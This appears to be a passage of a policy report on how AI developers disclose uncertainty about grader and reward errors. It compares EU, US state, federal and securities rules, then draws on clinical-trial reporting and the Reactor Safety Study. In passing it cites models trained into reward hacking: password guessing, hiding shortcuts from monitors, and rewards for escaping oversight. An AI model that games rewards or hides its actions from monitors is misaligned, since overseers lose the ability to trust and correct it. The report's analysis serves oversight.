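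Signatories must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an official checked an AI judge's verdicts on five samples and found them all correct, the judge's true error rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need to do so to answer any question about a judge's reliability.

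Two other provisions fit errors like the one Google found, in which a misplaced penalty led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Signatories must describe the limits of their safeguards, and the chapter gives the example of training that makes bad behaviour harder to identify later. They must also report changes that affect the wider risk landscape, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. Such an error in a released model's training would be reportable under either provision if it affected systemic risk.

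A signatory must update the report if it finds that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate, and must normally update it every six months for its most capable models. If an audit uncovered faulty environments after release, the signatory might therefore have to correct an earlier model's report. The public might not see the correction, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

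### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes the AI Omnibus, a set of recent amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule, although models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

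*Article 91* in the European Commission's text, consolidated in July 2026, gives the Commission its most useful power for learning about rewards, which is to request a developer's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. If a developer argued that its reward was reliable enough to prevent dangerous behaviour, the Commission could ask for the evidence. The article does not make clear whether a company that had never measured a grader's error would have to do so.

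The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

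The European Commission can also test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its 2026 regulation on these evaluations refers to access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Tests of a finished model seldom reveal which answers earned high rewards in training, so requesting training records would probably be more useful.

*Article 101* in the European Commission's text sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The grounds for a fine include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or through negligence. A developer could therefore be fined for an honest but careless error estimate, or for an answer that leaves out a known weakness.

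The Commission's strongest measure is to remove a model from the market. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier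 model.

The statute does not mention rewards. Its closest provision covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A reward that trained a model to hide its actions from monitors would be relevant to this provision, but the law doesn't require any statistics.

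SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also liable for misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

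This rule matters for reward uncertainty only when a developer uses a reward figure as evidence about catastrophic risk. It would not cover an inflated claim about how well a grader judges condolence letters, but it could cover a claim that graders almost never reward attempts to escape monitoring. A developer making the second claim would want records showing how it reached the figure. Because the rule applies to statements, a developer can avoid it by not publishing a figure.

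New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's SB 53 in requiring published safety frameworks and focusing on catastrophic risk. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not require reward statistics. However, an office with its own staff could develop more detailed expectations over time than regulators could under a law that relies mainly on the attorney general.

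### The White House accord and its auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to safety commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four promises centred on internal controls and independent audits: to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

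The companies set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

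According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". The statement describes controls that monitor alignment around critical areas and keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Password guessing is that kind of access, so an auditor examining these controls would have good reason to ask which training environments had rewarded it and how thoroughly the company had searched for other environments that did.

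The published commitments don't give the auditor a right to those records. They also don't specify what the audit must cover, how independent the auditor must be, how much evidence is enough, or who will read the result. As Stan notes, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm on 31 December, before the firm had examined anything.

Another difficulty is that the AI auditors may start work a month before the companies' minimum standards are due, whereas financial auditors check accounts against rules that already exist. The companies will also write the standards themselves. If a standard said only that a company must "review its graders regularly", an auditor could confirm that the reviews took place without finding out how often the graders were wrong.

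A separate federal framework may go further, but outsiders cannot check. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, says the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for the most capable models in early August and declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covers the White House meeting with leading AI companies that same week. The framework could contain a question about training rewards, but companies outside it and independent researchers cannot prepare for it.

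### Risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. It must include risk factors, which are the material facts that make the investment "speculative or risky". A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Anthropic would therefore have to discuss a reward error that threatened its sales or exposed it to large lawsuits, but it could omit a more common error that had little effect on the business, even if that error interested safety researchers.

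In a prospectus filed in September and quoted by Duball, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and states that errors, misalignment or security exploits could have real-world consequences when models act autonomously. Investors learn that misalignment is a business risk, but not how likely it is. Securities rules don't require a probability for each risk factor, and companies rarely volunteer one.

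Liability helps explain this style. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement of material fact in a registration statement, or over an omission that makes it misleading. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. The legal protection that public companies have for cautious forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer "our models may behave unexpectedly" to "our graders reward unsafe behaviour in 0.1% to 0.3% of cases", because only the second contains numbers that could turn out to be wrong.

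But writing that something "may" happen can also mislead if it already has. In cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over warnings that presented such risks as hypothetical. A developer that knew its environments had rewarded password guessing would be unwise to write only that this could happen, and would have to say that it had happened if the fact was important to investors.

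In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A court might treat an estimated error rate the same way. A company that reported an estimate of 2% would then be safer if it disclosed that the estimate came from 30 adult cases and had never been checked on children.

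In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It explained that it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A reader can therefore tell that the judgment is a forecast and not a measurement, but can't tell how confident Anthropic was in it. The same distinction would be useful in reports about rewards, where a developer may have measured some graders and only assumed that the rest are similar.

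### The FTC inquiry and the bills in Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

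Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for factual claims about its products before it makes them. If it says that tests prove a claim, it must have tests that do. A developer advertising a medical assistant as "trained to meet doctors' standards" would need evidence for that. The evidence could well include the grader's error rate, but the developer wouldn't have to publish it, and the FTC would have to ask to see it.

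Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article published that month in Transformer, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

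The SAFE AI Act would probably provide the best view of reward errors, since evaluators inside a company could examine graders during training. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could require evidence about rewards before granting approval. Under either act, much would depend on the evaluations the new regulator designed.

### Careful intervals or silence

Liability can encourage careful estimates because an unqualified claim is easier to challenge than a qualified one. If a medical grader turns out to do badly on children's cases, "Our medical grader is reliable" would be misleading, but "Our grader agreed with doctors on 880 of 1,000 adult cases, and we have not tested it on children" would still be true. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements and the *Omnicare* rule on opinions both favour developers that explain and document their methods.

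Such protection matters because honestly reported intervals sometimes miss the true value. If a developer publishes 95% intervals for 20 graders, and the errors are independent, one interval will miss on average, and the chance that at least one will miss is 64%. If a court treated every miss as a false statement, the developer would probably be liable even though its method worked as described. A developer that had kept its data and calculations could show that its statements were reasonable when it made them.

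The argument for silence is that a developer that publishes an error rate for its rewards takes on a legal risk of misstating it, which a competitor that publishes no figure avoids. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main rule against securities fraud unless it makes another statement misleading. SB 53 similarly prohibits misleading statements but doesn't require figures on rewards.

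A company's lawyers may see measuring the error as a legal risk. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Plaintiffs in such cases can usually demand relevant internal documents. A memo estimating that 5% of training environments rewarded unauthorised access would help them argue that the developer knew of the danger. A developer worried about such memos might measure less, which would be worse than keeping the results private because its own safety team would also lose the information.

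Some developers may publish estimates too vague to be wrong. If a developer's best estimate of a grader's error rate were 1% to 3%, reporting 0% to 30% would be legally safer but almost useless. Penalties for false statements don't discourage this, so a rule that requires intervals would also need to require developers to disclose the data and method behind them.

Developers seem more likely to stay silent than to give careful estimates in the United States, where reporting figures on rewards is voluntary and the figures are often public. The EU's rules favour careful estimates more strongly, since the Commission can request the information in confidence and fine a developer for an incomplete answer. This prediction is based on incentives, and Anthropic is a partial counterexample because it published rates of rewarded cheating with 95% intervals although none of these laws specifically required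 them.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the information | Wording or duty nearest to rewards | Does it require statistical uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | AI Office, on request; national authorities through it | "what the model is designed to optimise for" | No |
| Code of Practice, documentation form | Voluntary; most relevant developers have signed | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training steps, assumptions and optimisation target, in about 400 words | No; two significant figures for computing power and energy |
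| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary; most relevant developers have signed | AI Office by release; sometimes a public summary | "misalignment with human intent" as a source of risk | Partly; safety margins must allow for uncertainty, but words are enough |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | No |
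| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The public; a new state office | Management of catastrophic risk | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | External auditors and board committees | Controls that "monitor the alignment of models" | Not in the published commitments |
| Federal framework for frontier models | Voluntary; unpublished | US government | Unknown | Unknown |
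| Form S-1 | Required for a public share offering | Investors and the securities regulator | Facts that make an investment "speculative or risky" | No |
| FTC inquiry | Open; no finding announced | FTC | Evidence for claims about safety | Only if a claim depends on it |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations that the regulator would design | Undecided |

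## What does clinical trial reporting show about disclosing uncertainty?

Drug companies have reported uncertainty to regulators for decades, and researchers have studied how well the reporting rules work. The rules have worked best when companies had to choose their analysis before seeing the results and regulators could check the data themselves, and less well when nobody enforced them. AI developers could borrow several of these practices, although a training run differs from a drug trial in ways that limit what an error estimate can mean.

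### The documents of one drug trial

Suppose a company tests a new antidepressant on 400 adults with depression. A computer randomly assigns 200 of them to the drug and 200 to a placebo. The company wants to know how many people's symptoms have halved after eight weeks.

The first public document is the registration. eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) contains the US rules (42 CFR Part 11). They cover most drug trials with a link to the United States, apart from phase 1, the earliest tests in people. The company must register the trial on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry describes who can take part, how many people the company plans to enrol, and every primary and secondary outcome. The primary outcome is the measurement that matters most to the trial's conclusion. The entry contains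 no interval because there are no results yet, but it commits the company to the outcome that a later interval should describe.

The protocol is the plan for the trial, and the *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists 34 items it should cover. The company should explain how it chose the number of patients, how it will handle missing data, and which sensitivity analyses it will run to see whether different assumptions would change the result. With 200 people in each group, the example trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points, so readers can see in advance that it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Every version of the protocol should have a date and a record of what changed. A separate statistical analysis plan usually sets out the calculations in more detail.

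The company must post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. If it is seeking approval for the drug, it can postpone this by up to two years. For each outcome, it must give the number of people analysed and a measure of spread or precision. For each planned statistical analysis, it can give either a p-value or an estimate with a confidence interval "if calculated". (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect.) A company could therefore comply without stating a range for the drug's benefit. It must also upload the protocol and the analysis plan, but it can black out trade secrets.

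The regulator receives much more. Under a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, the full study report has appendices that include the protocol, statistical documentation and listings of individual patients' data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) version of the guideline has sections on dropouts, early looks at the data and multiple comparisons, any of which can make an interval misleading. According to Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, the FDA's statisticians also receive the raw data and run their own analyses. They can therefore recalculate an interval instead of relying on the company's.

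The journal article comes last, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for authors to report in it. For each primary and secondary outcome, they should give the estimated effect and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. They should also disclose any outcome or analysis they added later, explain how they handled missing data, and discuss possible bias and imprecision. CONSORT and SPIRIT are guidelines that journals and ethics committees can adopt, so authors who ignore them don't break the law.

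### Estimands

The company has to decide exactly what it is estimating before it can calculate an interval. In the example trial, 50 people stop taking the drug because of side effects, and 10 of them improve anyway. Another 20 people stop taking the placebo, and 5 of them improve. Among those who continue, 90 of 150 improve on the drug and 81 of 180 on the placebo.

| People who count as improved | Drug | Placebo | Difference, with 95% interval |
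|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose symptoms halved, even if they stopped treatment | 100 of 200 (50%) | 86 of 200 (43%) | 7 points (−3 to 17) |
| Only those who continued and whose symptoms halved; stopping is a failure | 90 of 200 (45%) | 81 of 200 (40.5%) | 4.5 points (−5 to 14) |
| Those whose symptoms halved, leaving out everyone who stopped | 90 of 150 (60%) | 81 of 180 (45%) | 15 points (4 to 26) |

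The company could announce a statistically significant benefit only by using the least trustworthy comparison, which leaves out the people who stopped treatment. Random assignment made the original groups similar, but the 150 people who could tolerate the drug may differ from the 180 who stayed on the placebo in ways that affect recovery.

FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the US edition of an addendum to ICH E9, a 1998 guideline on trial statistics. ICH E9 introduced the intention-to-treat principle, which calls for analysing people in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they continued treatment. The addendum keeps random assignment as the foundation but raises the question of whether the effect estimated this way is always the one that doctors and regulators most need to know.

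It recommends, but does not legally require, that the company define an estimand, "a precise description of the treatment effect reflecting the clinical question". ICON's *Measuring the impact of ICH E9(R1) on UK research protocols* (2025) lists the five attributes of an estimand: the treatment, the population, the outcome measured for each patient, the handling of intercurrent events, and the figure that summarises the outcome across the population. An intercurrent event, such as stopping the drug or dying, happens after treatment starts and affects what a later measurement means or whether it can be taken.

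A company can handle such an event in several ways. It can count everyone's symptoms whether or not they stopped (the "treatment policy" strategy) or count stopping as a failure (a "composite" strategy). It can also estimate what would have happened without the event, measure people only up to the event, or study only the kind of patient who would tolerate the drug. The last option requires strong assumptions, because nobody knows which people on the placebo would have tolerated the drug. FDA says that simply comparing the people who continued in each group, as in the 15-point result, is very hard to justify.

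The company should choose the estimand before the trial starts. Changing it partway through can make the trial less credible, and the company should normally record any change as a protocol amendment.

### The five attributes applied to a reward

A developer that reports a grader's error rate also has to choose an estimand. The table applies the five attributes to a hypothetical grader of medical answers.

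| Attribute | In the drug trial | For the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Drug or placebo | Which grader, and answers from which stage of training | Version 3 of the grader, last tenth of the run |
| Population | Adults with depression | Which tasks | Questions about children's medicines |
| Outcome | Whether symptoms halved | Whose judgments the grader should match | At least two of three paediatricians call the answer unsafe |
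| Intercurrent events | Stopping treatment | How to handle missing or disputed labels | Report disputed answers separately |
| Summary | Difference in the share who improved | Which figure | Share of highly rated answers that are unsafe |

The first attribute fits reward estimates least well, because a trial compares two treatments, whereas a reward estimate compares a grader's verdict with a better one, as in a study of a diagnostic test. Developers still need to report the stage of training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the cheap grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and a developer that left out the stage could truthfully report either figure.

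Labels need similar care. The FDA distinguishes missing data, which the company wanted but didn't get, from data that an intercurrent event has made hard to interpret. A label lost to a software fault is missing. If three doctors disagree because the question omits the patient's age, their labels exist but are hard to interpret.

The choice of how to treat disputed answers can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose doctors review 1,000 highly rated answers and agree that 840 are safe and 60 are unsafe, but disagree about the other 100. Leaving out the disputed answers gives an error rate of 6.7%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 8%. Counting every disputed answer as unsafe gives 16%.

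A tipping point analysis, one of the addendum's examples of a sensitivity analysis, shows how much this matters for a decision. If the developer allows an error rate of up to 10%, the grader fails once more than 40 of the 100 disputed answers count as unsafe. A reader who thinks most disputes involve real danger would reject the grader, while one who thinks most are about wording would accept it. Neither reader could decide this from the 5% to 8% interval.

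The addendum also warns that combining or comparing trials without specifying their estimands can mislead. A regulator comparing two AI developers could be misled in the same way. If one developer leaves out disputed answers and the other counts them as errors, the second will appear to have the worse grader because it reported more cautiously.

### What the FDA knew and what doctors read

Turner and colleagues tested whether published trial results matched the FDA's records. They collected the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. The FDA had judged each trial by the primary outcome the company chose in advance. The researchers judged each article by the first comparison with placebo it presented.

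| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 99%. In the FDA's records, 51% of the trials were positive, with an interval of 39% to 63%, which doesn't overlap the first. The interval for the published trials allowed for chance, but not for trials missing from the journals or results that authors had presented selectively.

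The journal articles also exaggerated the average benefit. It was 0.41 standard deviations of the patients' scores in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, and again the intervals did not overlap. Using the FDA's figures for only the published trials gave a benefit of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving out whole trials and 0.04 from how authors reported the published ones. Nine of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA's verdict omitted the original primary outcome.

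The study couldn't determine whether companies had withheld their negative results or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors choosing a treatment couldn't find those results in the journals.

The FDA had better figures because companies had to submit complete results to get a drug approved, and the agency could compare those results with the original plans. But this protected the FDA's decisions more than doctors'. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner et al. relied on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. The same gap could develop if an AI regulator learned a grader's full error rates in confidence and the public saw only the favourable ones.

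Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that were reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%. Journal articles still exaggerated the effect size, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10. The relative exaggeration fell less, from about 32% to 21%, because the newer drugs had smaller effects.

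Registration may have contributed. The 2022 study lists five negative trials of the drug vilazodone that had neither a registry number nor a journal article. All nine trials of vortioxetine, including four negative ones, had both. But different companies developed the two drugs, and the newer trials in the study were about three times as large as the older ones, which may have made them harder to ignore.

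### Positive results before and after registration

Trial registration is meant to stop researchers from measuring many things and reporting whichever looks best. Developers could easily do the same with graders. Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 85% of answers, and a developer tests it on ten random samples of 200 answers. The best sample will typically show about 89% agreement. If each sample's confidence interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true rate, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of the ten will. A developer that publishes only its best sample can therefore mislead readers even if it calculates every interval correctly.

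Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs of such selection in 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

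Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on an outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present those results as their main findings, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have looked positive, which is close to the earlier 57%.

They ruled out some other explanations, since the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed and journals had published nearly all of these large trials. However, registration and publication date coincide exactly, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. For example, newer heart drugs may have offered smaller benefits.

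Another weakness is that the study recorded whether a trial registered before publication, not before it began. Of the 25 later trials it lists, 18 started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. They can't have registered there at the start, although many probably had a fixed protocol. The results fit the idea that choosing outcomes in advance reduces false positives, but the size of the drop is a poor estimate of the effect of registration alone.

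*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) compared registered and unregistered trials. It found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). Trials that were registered too late to rule out a change of outcome, or never registered, had favourable results 76% of the time, compared with 64% for trials registered in time. The researchers didn't consider this smaller difference statistically significant. Careful researchers may also be more likely to register their trials, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

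### Switched outcomes and late results

A public plan helps only if someone compares it with the results. The COMPare project did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues reported the findings in 2019. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. On average, articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included about five undeclared new outcomes. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

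All five journals endorsed CONSORT, under which authors should declare such changes. Endorsement may still help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review covering 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 checklist items, though they caution that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference. An article can report more items and still switch its main outcome. COMPare could detect the switches because the trial plans were public and dated, but the team couldn't force corrections.

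Many trials also miss the deadline for posting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were legally due to report on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% had reported within a year, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-industry sponsors.

*Update on the clinical trial landscape* shows a more encouraging trend. The median time to report fell from 29 months for 2007 to 12 months for 2015 and 10 months for 2020. The 2020 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out trials that had not yet posted results when the researchers collected their data.

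The law allows fines that can grow by thousands of dollars a day, and the government can withhold research grants. But the FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect. By the end of 2024, it had sent only a handful and had collected no fines. A sponsor that missed the deadline therefore had little reason to expect a penalty.

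The threat of losing approval was much more effective. A company that withheld trial results from the FDA risked being unable to sell its drug, and the FDA's files were complete enough that researchers judged the journals against them. Companies' better record on public posting may have a similar cause, since they need the FDA's cooperation repeatedly. An AI regulator without the power to delay a release would have to rely on fines, and the American experience suggests it would need to impose them early and visibly.

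### Random assignment and the population of tasks

Random assignment gives a drug trial's confidence interval a clear meaning. Only chance makes the two groups differ at the start, and the interval shows how large a difference chance could produce. A frontier training run has no comparison group. The developer can estimate how often the grader was wrong but cannot observe how the model would have turned out with a better grader. It could compare several small models trained with each of two graders, but the result might not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

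Random sampling does carry over to AI training. If a developer picks 500 highly rated answers at random from the training records and experts reject 25, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%. The interval is valid for the highly rated answers in that run, as judged by those experts. It would not be valid if staff had picked the answers because they looked interesting.

The choice of tasks causes more difficulty. People with depression exist independently of any drug trial, so outsiders can ask whether the patients in a trial resemble those who will take the drug. A developer creates or buys its own training tasks, and its choices can lower the average grader error without improving any existing grader. For example, if 1,000 environments have an average grader error of 10%, adding 1,000 simple ones with perfect graders lowers the average to 5%.

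Trials have a milder version of this problem, because companies can recruit patients who are younger or healthier than usual. Trial reports address it by publishing the eligibility criteria and describing the people who took part. A developer could similarly settle on its list of environments before measuring anything and report how much of the training came from each group of environments. Readers might still dispute the choice, but they could see how it affected the average.

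### Graders that change during training

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, which normally stays the same throughout and doesn't adapt to the outcome measure, a model in training adapts to its grader. The developer may also replace the grader during training. Either change can leave the developer with an outdated error rate, even if it follows its plan exactly.

Trial statisticians allow some changes to a trial if the protocol sets the rules for making them. Such trials have what are called adaptive designs, and CONSORT has an extension for reporting them. A developer could likewise set its procedure for expert checks in advance while remaining free to change the grader. For example, it could commit to having the same experts judge 200 random answers after each tenth of the run and to reporting all ten results, which would prevent it from publishing only the best one. If it replaced the grader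 halfway, it would start a new series and state why.

The team that builds the grader should not see the experts' labels, because it could then tune the grader to those answers. But someone has to see the results during the run, in case the grader is failing badly. Clinical trials often give this job to a data monitoring committee, which reviews early results and can recommend stopping. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* recommends that trial protocols state whether the committee is independent of the company and who makes the final decision. For a training run, an external auditor or a separate internal team could hold the labels and tell the developer only the error rate, or only whether it exceeds an agreed limit.

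### Planned estimates and unexpected faults

Planning analyses in advance works well for questions people know to ask, but nobody can plan to count a kind of reward hacking they haven't imagined. Anthropic's staff discovered the password guessing by reading training records. A rule that allowed only planned analyses would have kept one of the most informative findings out of the system card.

Drug trials report harms differently from benefits. Under the rules in the eCFR, a company must list every type of serious harm in each group, whether or not it was expected, along with other harms that affect more than 5% of a group. For each harm, the company gives the number of people affected and the number at risk. A developer could similarly report its planned error rates alongside an open list of faults discovered during training, with the number of episodes affected and the number checked. The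 number checked is essential because a developer that looks harder will find more faults.

Unplanned analyses can also be valuable if readers know they were unplanned. The FDA asks companies to state whether they planned each analysis in advance, added it before learning which patients received which treatment, or added it afterwards. An AI developer could label its analyses in a similar way. If it decided to calculate an error rate only after seeing the data, the result could help show where to look next, but it would be weaker evidence that a grader was reliable than a planned analysis would be.

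### Deadlines and corrections

The one-year deadline for reporting trial results would be too slow for AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a report on Fable 5's rewards could arrive after most users had switched to a newer model. The main estimates would have to be ready at release, when the EU's code of practice already calls for a Model Report.

The rules on corrections are easier to adopt. Under the US rules, a company that discovers an error in its posted results has 25 days to correct or address it, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version public. The duty to correct errors ends once the company has posted all the required results and dealt with any problems the site's reviewers have raised. For an AI model, that duty should last as long as people use the model.

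## How have published error ranges misled their readers?

In 1975, the US government published error ranges for the risk of nuclear accidents. Three years later, a review found the ranges far too narrow, and the regulator stopped treating the overall estimate as reliable. Experiments suggest that such ranges mislead partly because readers notice a range but pay little attention to its width. Climate scientists and bank regulators have developed partial remedies, though a developer can still choose the calculation that produces the best-looking range.

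### The Reactor Safety Study

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. No commercial reactor core had ever melted, so the team couldn't count past accidents. It used event trees, which follow a fault forward through the failures that might come next, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. It then combined failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, and for their operators, into an accident probability for the whole plant.

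The executive summary gives the result, one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, without a range. Notes under its graphs give a factor of 5 in either direction for the probability of nuclear accidents and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths. If the factor of 5 also applies to core melts, the chance of one would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, the yearly chance would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 40, but the summary gives only 1 in 200. It also compares the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people to that of a meteor doing so.

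After complaints from Congress, the commission appointed seven experts to review the study, including some of its earlier critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They called the factor of 5 too small but did not propose a replacement.

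Their most striking example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in 10¹² attempts. If one failure in a hundred spread to the other rods, the probability would be one in a million. The study treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

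√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The bounds differed by a factor of a million, but the study replaced them with a single figure and didn't carry that uncertainty through to its final range.

The study also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Many of those 98 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that had cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt tenfold. A developer would make a similar mistake if it measured two graders and applied the resulting error range to a hundred.

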